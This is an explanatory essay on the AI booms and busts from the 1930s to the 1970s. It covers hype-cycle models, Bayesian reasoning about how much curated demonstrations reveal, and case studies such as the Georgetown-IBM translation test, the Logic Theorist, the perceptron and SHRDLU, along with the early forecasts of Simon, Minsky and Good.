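# The AI booms of the 1980s and 2010s and what they teach about forecasting AI capability

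## What a hype cycle is and what a demonstration can show

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. It became an academic discipline at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its history has run in bursts, some of which began before the field had a name. In each burst, a new kind of machine did something that had seemed to need a human mind, and many journalists, investors and researchers concluded that machines would soon do most other things too. They were wrong about the timing in every burst before the present one. Whether an impressive new system means that human-level general intelligence is near depends on what engineers could demonstrate if it were still far off.

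Human-level general intelligence is the ability of one system to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Many authors use the terms AGI (artificial general intelligence) or HLMI (human-level or high-level machine intelligence), with varying meanings. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson prefers a milestone that needs no definition of intelligence, the point at which computers and software earn as much income as human workers do. A demonstration is a public showing of a system on tasks chosen in advance. Examples include a chess match against a champion and a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

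### Four things that "boom" and "bust" run together

The term "AI boom" covers at least four things that people tend to talk about as one: expectations of the technology, funding for it, capability (what the systems can technically do), and deployment (how much regular work they do outside tests and trials). A hype cycle is a rise in expectations and funding around a technology, followed by disappointment and sometimes recovery. An AI winter, a phrase from the 1980s, is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Neither definition includes capability or deployment, which matters because the four have often diverged.

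Expectations about a machine can rise and collapse while hardly anyone owns one. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) recounts how serious people in the United States argued about automation until the mid-1960s, when the debate suddenly stopped. At that time there were only about 16,000 computers. The article begins its story with ENIAC, which weighed 30 tons and at first had memory for twenty ten-digit numbers.

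The 2010s offer a better-measured case. In *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) collected 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They reasoned that a new kind of automation should change which jobs machines take over, but they found no such change. Twenty-five mundane features of a job, such as whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, explained more than half the variation in automation, and the best predictive model was the same at the end of the period as at the beginning. Yet the press announced an automation revolution almost continuously during these years. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson concedes that changes in how people use words may hide a rise in the overall level of automation, since an expert in 2019 may want more from a job before calling it "highly automated" than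 one in 1999 did. Such changes less easily explain the finding about which jobs were automated. In May 2025 he added that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had changed little, though those data run only to about 2024, early in the use of language models at work. Language models are systems that learn to predict text and then, usually after further training, answer questions and carry out tasks.

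AI capability has grown more steadily than excitement about it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson describes seventy years in which computer hardware improved at a fairly even pace, algorithms in many areas improved at a similar pace, and plenty of work continued even when interest was lowest. Investment followed a different pattern from either. By his reading of share prices, technology firms gained more relative to the rest of the market during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s than at any time in the decade or so before he spoke, and AI was only one part of what dot-com investors hoped for.

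Expectations about AI include both hopes and fears. HackerNoon's *Long Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* describes a study that tracked sixteen of them in articles about AI from 1986 to 2016. The share of articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s, and hope for benefits in healthcare also grew. A rise in press attention may therefore reflect more alarm, more optimism or both.

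### How regular the bursts are

Hanson claims that a burst of excitement and worry about automation comes roughly every thirty years, with bursts in the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s and the 2010s. On the podcast he adds one in the 1910s and an alarm in the 1820s, when people feared that machines would take all the jobs. He uses "excitement" to mean things one could in principle count, such as investment in firms, students moving into computer science, and gushing or fearful articles.

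He has a personal stake in the pattern. In Hanson, in *This Time Isn’t Different*|

In a blog post, Robin Hanson recalls reading two articles around 1983, one of them on AI by the researcher Doug Lenat, and giving up a physics Ph.D. at Chicago for an AI job at Lockheed in Silicon Valley. In a review of a book by Martin Ford for Reason, he points out that the people who gave warnings like Ford's in the 1960s were top academics with a large press following, so foolishness does not drive these bursts of interest in AI.

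The booms are less regularly spaced than the slogan suggests. Those of the 1960s and 1980s were only about twenty years apart. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson put the booms in the 1930s, the "60s, 70s" and the 1990s, and in the blog post he wrote only of "every few decades for centuries". Four or five episodes whose dates vary between accounts cannot establish a regular interval. They do support the weaker claim that such bursts recur, and that people in one find it hard to see how much it resembles the last.

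Other writers divide the history differently. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, also finds a thirty-year cycle, but his landmarks are 1958, 1988 and 2018, and in each cycle a run of striking results is followed by an attack from philosophers. He takes the pattern from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who described "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". Chauvet's dates are also inexact, since he labels the first critique 1958 but says Dreyfus began his attacks in the early sixties. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, divides the history by funding and technique, with one winter from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) proposes a further, forgotten wave, built around web pages that programs could interpret and act on.

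In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr observes that worry about technology has often appeared when economic growth slowed. During the Great Depression, for example, Alvin Hansen feared that innovation had run out, and Keynes wrote on technology and unemployment. Slow growth explains fear of technology better than it explains investors' enthusiasm. But if it explains even part of that fear, the level of public concern is a poor measure of what engineers have achieved.

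### Gartner's curve

The American research and advisory firm Gartner popularized the phrase "hype cycle" and sells a chart of the same name. The chart has five stages. An "innovation trigger" brings publicity, often before anyone can buy a working product. Early success stories lead to a "peak of inflated expectations", when companies start many projects, most of which fail to deliver. Setbacks and impatience then bring a "trough of disillusionment". Products that survive climb a "slope of enlightenment" and reach a "plateau of productivity", where their use becomes ordinary. According to *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018), Gartner publishes around 100 of these charts a year, covering about 1,900 technologies.

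Underneath the single line lie two curves, as *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) explains. In symbols:

height of the curve at time t = E(t) + M(t)

E(t) stands for expectations and is bell-shaped. M(t) stands for the maturity of the technology and is S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it levels off. The trough is the stretch in which E has already fallen and M has not yet risen much. If M never rises, the line goes down and stays down, so the recovery on the chart is an assumption about the technology and cannot serve as a forecast of it. The system administrator and blogger David Gerard, who traces the chart to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick, notes that Fosdick reserved the later growth for technologies "with a future". The chart also adds what people expect to what the technology can do, although the two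 have no common unit and a historian of AI needs to keep them separate.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, checked whether technologies follow the curve using Gartner's own technology databases, and found incongruities in the firm's reports. They suggested fitting the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery into older models of how technologies age, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model. *A simple interpretation* (2014) had reported that researchers had scarcely managed to verify the curve by experiment, and had remarked that its popularity with corporate clients seemed to be taken as proof. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) still found few systematic tests with real-time data. The curve is hard to test partly because researchers have used web traffic and event attendance as stand-ins for expectations, and neither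 records what people believed.

Nor is it easy to tell where on the curve a technology stands. Gartner had machine learning at the peak in August 2016, as Bushell-Embling (2016), in *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype*, reported. In 2024 a Gartner analyst told EngineerIT's *Gartner 2024 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies highlights developer productivity, total experience*|

 that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was "over the peak". Senator, writing later, has it just approaching the peak. Machine learning and generative AI are different entries on the chart, so Gartner did not contradict itself. The ease of starting a fresh curve whenever a technology takes a new name is, however, a reason to doubt that the chart could ever be wrong.

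Senator's own scheme is less tidy but probably more useful. A boom may end in disillusionment, as he thinks happened with expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s. Expectations may instead fall slowly to a realistic level, without a trough. Or the boom may end in what he calls explosion, when the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet did after the excesses of the late 1990s. In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, Hanson forecast that the 2010s boom would end in a bust. On Senator's scheme, that is one of several possible outcomes, and knowing that a boom is under way is not enough to tell which one will follow.

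### Weighing a demonstration

If the shape of the excitement is a weak guide, the machines themselves might be a better one. In every boom, Hanson told AI Impacts, the main evidence people offer is that the demonstrations are impressive and new. He does not deny that they are. What matters is how much more likely such a demonstration is if human-level general intelligence is near than if it is far. To make "near" definite, let it mean within twenty years. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

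posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(demonstration, if near) ÷ P(demonstration, if far)

The prior odds are the odds a person gives that the goal is near before seeing the demonstration, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give afterwards. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and judges the demonstration twice as likely if the goal is near as if it is not. The ratio is 2, so the new odds are 2 to 9 and the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%. With a ratio of 1, the probability would stay at 10%, however impressive the performance.

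Most of the disagreement is about the denominator, the probability of seeing the demonstration if general intelligence is still far off. According to Hanson, people in the 1960s thought that anything able to play chess had to be smart, and that solving chess would lead to everything else. On that view, a machine chess champion was nearly impossible while general intelligence remained far off, so the ratio was enormous. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it could do almost nothing else. People had done the arithmetic correctly but had badly underestimated how well a narrow machine could play chess.

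When builders choose which successes to show, the ratio moves towards 1, as a second invented example shows. Suppose that a system built when the goal is near would succeed at any given hard task 80% of the time, and one built when it is far only 10% of the time. If an outsider picks one task at random and the system succeeds, the ratio is 8, and odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, or 47%. Now suppose the builders instead try the same system on twenty tasks in private and show the public one success. They are almost certain to have one if the goal is near. If it is far, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one success is still 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The ratio drops to roughly 1.14, and the probability rises only from 10% to 11%. Publishing all twenty results would have been much more informative, because the public could expect about sixteen successes if the goal is near and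 about two if it is far.

Builders can also shape the task to suit the machine, or the machine to suit the task. Hanson wrote a parable about this around 1986, when he was working in the field. A king pays for a search for gold. The researchers find none, so they build sand hills in view of the castle and bury polished gold bars in them. Their diggers will strike gold in those hills whether or not there is any in the real ones, so the ratio is exactly 1. In a postscript, Hanson adds that the real hills did contain gold. An uninformative demonstration is also no evidence that the goal is far away.

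One way to judge a real system is to list what its builders left out. Hanson says experienced researchers can look at AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and name the simplifying assumptions that made its problem easier. Benchmarks offer some protection against builders choosing an easy problem, since the people who write the tasks are often not the people who build the system. But once a test is public, engineers can work towards it, which makes a high score more likely whether or not the system has the broader ability the test is meant to measure.

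The best reason to take a long run of successes seriously is that evidence from several demonstrations can add up. If five demonstrations are independent and each has a ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to 32 and raise the invented 10% to 78%. But five results from one method, on tasks that share the same simplifications, may be little stronger as evidence than one. Success is much stronger evidence when the tasks are unlike each other and outsiders chose them after the builders had finished.

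Deployment avoids some of the selection in demonstrations, because customers bring problems that the builders didn't choose, but it provides evidence later. Hanson prefers tracking wages and automation to watching demonstrations, though he grants that indirect measures can give earlier warning.

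## Early thinking machines and bold predictions, 1930s to mid-1960s

Westinghouse built Elektro, a seven-foot metal man, to advertise electrical goods. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, it walked, counted on its fingers, smoked a cigarette and told jokes. It appeared to understand orders that a presenter spoke into a telephone handset, but its circuits responded only to the number and timing of the bursts of sound, so any words with the right rhythm would have worked. Each pattern tripped relays that started a motor or a record player, which played Elektro's recorded speech. Photoelectric cells let it tell a red light from a green one.

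Elektro was a show, and the serious worry of the decade was about jobs. Unemployment in the United States reached about a quarter of the workforce in 1933. Keynes had already called this worry "technological unemployment", by which he meant that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. People blamed tractors, assembly lines and automatic telephone exchanges, which nobody thought were intelligent. Hanson includes the 1930s in his list of bursts because he counts excitement about automation, but we can learn little from it about how people judge machines that appear to think.

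The two subjects came together after the war, when newspapers began to call the new computers "electronic brains". In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that automatic machines would compete with clerks as well as manual workers. He expected unemployment that would make the depression of the thirties "seem a pleasant joke", according to The American Interest. Over the next eight years, three demonstrations gave people more definite reasons to think machines could do mental work.

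### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and fed them to an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, Eisenhower's wartime interpreter, organised the test. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a practical experiment. His colleague Paul Garvin did the linguistic work, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program.

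Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how it worked. The dictionary held 250 items, some of them whole words and others stems or endings. Each had at most two English equivalents and a set of numerical codes. Six rules used the codes to decide which equivalent to print and whether to swap the order of neighbouring words. One of the showpiece sentences came out as "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." The program produced parts of it as follows:

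1. The first Russian word had only one equivalent, "magnitude", so the program copied it out.
2. The next stem, *ugl-*, could mean "coal" or "angle". Its code, 121, sent the program to the following item to look for a 221 (take the first meaning) or a 222 (take the second). The ending *-a* carried 222, so the program chose "angle".
3. That ending had a code of its own, 131, which sent the program back to look for a 23. Finding none, it printed the ending's first equivalent, "of", and put it in front of the noun, giving "of angle".
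4. Near the end of the sentence, the preposition *k* could mean "to" or "for", and a 221 on the stem for "radius" settled on "to". The ending of "radius" would have added another "to", but this time the program did find a 23, on the preposition, and printed nothing.

None of this required the program to distinguish nouns from verbs. IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) reports that the linguists had first tried the rules on government officials and others in Washington who knew no Russian. These people also produced the right translations by following the written instructions.

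The builders had chosen the sentences as carefully as the rules. There were a little over sixty, mostly about chemistry, and many were variations on a few patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". None were questions, negatives or compound sentences. Garvin stored the main verbs whole, so the program did not have to process their endings. For each Russian case ending, the program printed either nothing or one preposition that he had picked arbitrarily. Hutchins thinks the chemistry rules could have handled more sentences of the same patterns with a bigger dictionary. But Garvin had written entries and codes specifically for the demonstration's sentences on politics, law and military affairs. Hutchins notes in a longer account, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, that newspapers preferred to print these sentences.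 Readers therefore judged the program's range by the examples that gave the weakest evidence of it.

Dostert predicted that within "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages. He estimated that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told reporters that the company would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years. Dostert also said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other, and he called the test "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the Wright brothers' first flights. Some of the bold predictions may have come from reporters. The New York Herald Tribune predicted that the machine would eventually be able to translate "She taxied her plane on the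 apron and then went home to do housework", but no other newspaper carried this prediction, and Hutchins concludes that it was probably the journalist's own.

Georgetown got no official support for further research until June 1956. The enlarged team examined the 1954 codes for a few months, then abandoned them. By January 1957, the earlier of Dostert's two dates, four groups at Georgetown were each trying a different method. Their later systems translated texts that nobody had prepared for them, and the output needed heavy editing. The government committee known as ALPAC criticized them for this in 1966, comparing their output with the clean output of 1954. Hutchins considers that comparison unfair, because the 1954 system was a showcase built to attract funds, which it did. Its clean output was therefore no indication of how far away general translation was.

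### Proofs by search

The second demonstration came closer to what most people would call reasoning. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program dealt with the simplest part of the book, the propositional calculus, which covers statements joined by "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then". Newell, Shaw and Simon explained in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) that they wanted it to show how anyone manages to solve a difficult problem.

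A computer could in principle derive one statement after another from the axioms until it reached the theorem it was meant to prove. The three estimated that procedures of this kind would take thousands of years to reach theorem 2.45. The Logic Theorist therefore worked backwards from the theorem, using rules of thumb that they called heuristics. It first looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the goal by substituting one expression for another. If that failed, it looked for a known statement of the form "if A, then the goal" and tried to prove A instead. It could also chain implications. To prove "if A then C", it might find a known "if A then B" and take "if B then C" as its new goal.

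An early theorem in the book, "if p implies not-p, then not-p", shows the first method at work:

axiom: (A or A) → A

put not-p for A: (not-p or not-p) → not-p

by the definition of "→": (p → not-p) → not-p

The last step works because *Principia* defines "x → y" as "not-x or y".

The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. For theorem 2.85 it found a new proof that was better than the one in the book, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. That article is too generous in concluding that the program could prove theorems as well as a talented mathematician. In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the same part of *Principia* that used no heuristics. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) explains that the propositional calculus has a decision procedure, a mechanical method that always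 settles whether a formula is a theorem. Wang's program removed the logical connectives one at a time, replacing each formula with one or two simpler ones, until only letters remained. Theorem 2.45, for example, is "if not (P or Q), then not P". In three steps Wang's program reduced it to the claim that P implies P or Q, which holds because P appears on both sides.

The Logic Theorist had taken twelve minutes to prove that theorem, and Wang's program took about three seconds. On theorem 2.31, the Logic Theorist had given up after 23 minutes, while Wang's program needed about six seconds. It proved more than 200 theorems in 37 minutes, and spent less than three of those minutes on the proving itself. Wang used a faster computer, and he granted that people would object to comparing two such different approaches. Newell, Shaw and Simon were also less interested in speed than in how a solver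 searches for a solution. But proving these theorems had seemed to require insight, and Wang showed that a procedure with no insight could do it better, which changes what the 38 proofs are evidence of.

Another of Wang's programs showed more clearly that a machine could recognize true propositions yet be poor at judging which were worth proving. In an hour, it formed and tested about 14,000 propositions and stored about 1,000 of them as supposedly nontrivial theorems. Wang was disappointed because its crude tests had thrown out too few trivial ones. Even so, he expected machines to prove difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future".

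### A machine that learned left from right

Newell, Shaw and Simon had written the Logic Theorist's methods themselves, but Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that would use examples to find its own way of telling things apart. The US Navy funded his work on the perceptron, which Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* calls the most important of the early neural networks. In July 1958 he and the Navy showed reporters a simulation of a perceptron on an IBM 704. After about fifty attempts, the computer could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

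A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and answers 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if it is not. In the form that became standard:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + b > 0, otherwise y = 0

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are their weights, and b sets the threshold. After each example the machine compares its answer y with the correct answer t and adjusts every weight:

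new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

The constant η sets the step size, and b changes like the weight of an input that is always 1. When the output is correct, t − y is zero and neither the weights nor b change. If the machine outputs 0 when it should have output 1, the weights of all the active inputs increase.

The smallest case has one sensor on the left and one on the right, and the correct answer is 1 for a mark on the left and 0 for a mark on the right. Here b stays at zero, both weights start at zero, and η is 1. The first left-marked card gives a total of 0 and the answer 0, which is wrong, so the left weight rises to 1. A right-marked card still gives 0, which is correct. From then on the machine gets every card right.

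Rosenblatt and others later proved that if any set of weights separates the two classes, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. For some simple problems, no such weights exist. Suppose the machine should answer 1 only when exactly one of two sensors is on. With both off it must answer 0, so b cannot be positive. With either one on it must answer 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. But then w₁ + w₂ + b is positive too, and the machine wrongly answers 1 when both are on. A machine with one layer of adjustable weights therefore cannot learn this task, however long it trains.

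The New York Times reported on 8 July 1958 that the Navy expected the device to be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself" and be conscious of its existence. A first perceptron that could read and write was expected in about a year, at a cost of $100,000. Rosenblatt's group did build a machine, the Mark I, which used 400 photocells and learned to recognise simple shapes and letters. Few forecasts of the period went so far beyond what had been demonstrated. Readers had good reason to doubt the timetable, but the technique proved the most lasting of the three methods, since deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, also works by adjusting weights to reduce errors.

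### Why chess seemed to be the key

Many of the field's founders believed that a small number of general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on this belief. They recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck add that somebody might have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

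In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that the hard part would be matching the potential intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". He thought a machine to match a baby would cost many times more, and one to match a baby Newton only a little more than that. Although he doubted that chess was the right place to start, he still expected quick success.

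Researchers also had a financial reason to make bold predictions. Early AI depended on large computers and a few wealthy sponsors, mostly military, and had little to sell. According to Communications of the ACM, the field's health therefore depended on persuading those sponsors that spectacular success was near. The researchers may well have believed their predictions, but they had few reasons to make more cautious ones.

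### What the pioneers predicted

The predictions below are those with a date or a rough period. The calendar years are calculated from the speakers' own figures.

| Who and when | What would exist | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer as world chess champion; computer music that critics accept as having aesthetic value | 1967 |
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 |
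| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines that "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" |
| Good, 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", better than any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
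| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1984 to 2004 |

Good was the most careful of the three, since he gave ranges and revised them. His 1959 guess applied only if the work was done within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from about 1979 to about 1994, so the expected wait grew from about 20 years to about 24. In 1962 he estimated the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion.

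In his 1957 talk, Simon also claimed that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. He gave no year for this, although he did for his chess prediction, and Deep Blue's victory came thirty years after that date.

### Which quotations stand

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", which is perhaps the most famous forecast in the field. Writers often quote it without its context and sometimes misdate it (The American Interest puts it in 1956). Muehlhauser went back to the passage and found that it is about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work that required flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face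 services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level general intelligence.

The correction is right about jobs but less convincing about capability. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still leave him the typing. Simon himself separated what would be possible "technologically" within twenty years from what would happen "economically", which was that people would keep some jobs. Another passage of his, from 1960 and quoted in Communications of the ACM, is harder to read as a modest forecast. He wrote that in "much less than 25 years" there would be the technical capability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He seems to have forecast machines that could do the work, though not a world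 without human workers.

There is much stronger reason to doubt the best-known Minsky quotation. In November 1970 Life magazine printed an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach described things he had never seen and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It claimed that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, but according to a later historian, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

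Minsky later said that his view at the time had been much looser, in line with the computer scientist John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could trace McCarthy's remark back no further than 1977 and Minsky's endorsement of it no further than 1981. Minsky's denial is good evidence that Darrach's quotation is unreliable, but his recollection is weaker evidence of what he expected in 1970, because his genuine 1967 prediction was "within a generation". Without the Life quotation, the record is less absurd, but Minsky's and Simon's predictions were still decades too early.

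The record is also lopsided. Most early papers in the field contained no forecast of when general intelligence would arrive, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write on the subject. But in 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more optimistic. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce replied. He had opened his lecture by admitting that he was no expert on computers, but he was closer to right on this point than the experts were.

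### The automation scare

Meanwhile, a larger public argument about work relied less on laboratory results than on economic statistics. In 1964 a group of 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists, calling itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, sent an open letter to President Lyndon Johnson. They wrote that computers combined with automatic machinery had an "almost unlimited capacity" to produce, and that the economy was running out of places for workers. They proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. According to The American Interest, their evidence was that productivity had grown by more than 3.5% a year for three years, while unemployment had stayed high since the recession of 1958. They concluded that machines were displacing people and that productivity would grow even faster.

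There was little evidence for the theory in factories. In 1961 General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work near Trenton, New Jersey, where it lifted red-hot door handles off a line and dropped them into cooling liquid. A few years later a Unimate poured a can of beer on television. But labour was plentiful, manufacturers were wary of an expensive and unproven machine, and the American robot industry fizzled out. John Diebold, the consultant who did most to promote automation, complained that its critics relied on anecdotes because nobody had hard facts about its spread.

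Johnson's National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, created in 1964, looked for those facts. In 1966 it rejected the idea that the country was on the verge of an economic transformation, writing, "We dissent from this view." Its survey of the 36 largest industries found automation spreading much more slowly than the stories suggested, and in sixteen of them it expected none in the next decade. It blamed unemployment on weak demand, which the government could have remedied by taxing less or spending more. By then the unemployment problem had largely gone away. The economy was growing, the Vietnam War was adding to demand, and unemployment went on to fall to 3.4%. Automation began to do serious harm to American industry only after the recession of 1973–74, when hardly anyone was still debating it.

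## Criticism, funding cuts and the disputed first winter, 1965 to 1979

The Logic Theorist and many later programs solved problems by searching for a chain of steps that led to the goal. Their builders had some reason to think that the same methods would solve harder problems on faster computers. By the mid-1970s most of them had learned that this was wrong, and some of their sponsors had stopped funding them. Historians still disagree about how much of the field the cuts affected.

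### The combinatorial explosion

Suppose a program has 10 choices at every step. The number of paths it may have to examine is:

paths = (choices per step)^(number of steps)

If each step offers ten choices, a six-step solution is one of a million possible paths, and a twenty-step solution is one of 10²⁰. A computer that checks a million paths a second can search all the six-step paths in one second, but would need about three million years to search all the twenty-step paths. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time.

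Choosing better helps far more. If a rule of thumb could eliminate eight of the ten choices at each step without ever discarding the right one, the twenty-step problem would shrink to 2²⁰ paths, about a million, and the slow computer would finish in a second. But someone has to find such rules, and those that work for logic don't help with translating Russian. A small demonstration also gives little idea of whether the rules are good enough, because on a three-step problem even a program with no rules has only 1,000 paths to check.

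In the early 1970s computer scientists defined this difficulty more precisely. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a quick method for solving any one of them would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

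One NP-complete problem is deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be made true by assigning "true" or "false" to each of its letters. A formula with 3 letters has 8 possible assignments, and one with 50 has about 10¹⁵. Hao Wang's fast theorem prover of 1958 worked on a closely related problem, since a formula is a theorem exactly when every assignment makes it true. Wang's task was easier because the theorems in *Principia* are short.

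The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, quoted in Communications of the ACM, writes that AI researchers found NP-complete problems, or worse, everywhere they looked, including in planning, learning and game playing. Until then, they could blame a program's failure on a slow computer or an undiscovered trick. Now they knew that a trick that always worked would also solve many other problems that had defeated everybody else. But the theory is about worst cases. People plan journeys and understand sentences without solving every possible planning or language problem, so NP-completeness was much stronger evidence against a single all-purpose search method than against AI in general.

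### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

At MIT, Marvin Minsky's students cut down the number of choices by using micro-worlds, small artificial settings such as a table of toy blocks. Programs worked in these settings because their builders had left almost everything out. The most famous was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. It simulated a robot arm that could stack blocks of various shapes, sizes and colours on a table. The user typed English on a teletype, the program typed its replies, and a screen showed the blocks in outline. The following year the journal *Cognitive Psychology* gave the thesis a whole issue.

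According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the extreme simplicity of this world let Winograd combine the analysis of sentences with the model of the table. He wrote each verb as a subroutine, a small program of its own. For a command such as "put the blue block on the green block", the work went roughly as follows:

1. The program split the sentence into a verb, a thing to move and a place to put it.
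2. It turned "the blue block" into a search through its list of objects for one that was both blue and a block. If several objects matched, it could point out the ambiguity.
3. The subroutine for "put" checked whether anything stood on either block. If something did, moving it out of the way became a new goal, to complete first.
4. The program moved the simulated arm, updated its list and kept a record of what it had done and why. It used this record to answer later questions about its own actions.

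One question in the published dialogue was whether anything was "bigger than every pyramid" but narrower than the thing supporting it. Most people need to read that twice. SHRDLU needed only to apply two tests to each object x on the table:

size(x) > size(p), for every pyramid p

width(x) < width(y), where y is the object that supports x

With a dozen objects, this takes fewer than two hundred comparisons. Words in the micro-world also had meanings fixed in advance. A block was an item on a list, and no block was ever borrowed, wet or partly hidden.

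A person who could answer such questions, work out what "it" referred to and notice when a question was ambiguous would know English, so readers of the dialogue found it easy to credit the program with something similar. Researchers hoped that its techniques would lead to more general understanding of language, but they did not. In a 1991 oral history interview, Winograd said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even on blocks. By "scripted" he presumably meant that he picked sentences he knew the program could handle, since it did compute its replies. He said this twenty years later, after leaving AI research, but he had little to gain by criticizing his own best-known work.

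His second admission matters more for judging demonstrations, because readers could tell from the dialogue that SHRDLU knew only about blocks, but not how often it failed on sentences about blocks that Winograd had not chosen. Programmers call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system fails abruptly when a case differs slightly from those its builder prepared it for. Having strangers type their own sentences for a week would have exposed it. Textbooks continued to print extracts from the dialogue for decades.

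### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had objected to this way of reading early successes. He later expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The alchemists in the report's title had some real results, such as extracting quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and concluded that they could also turn lead into gold.

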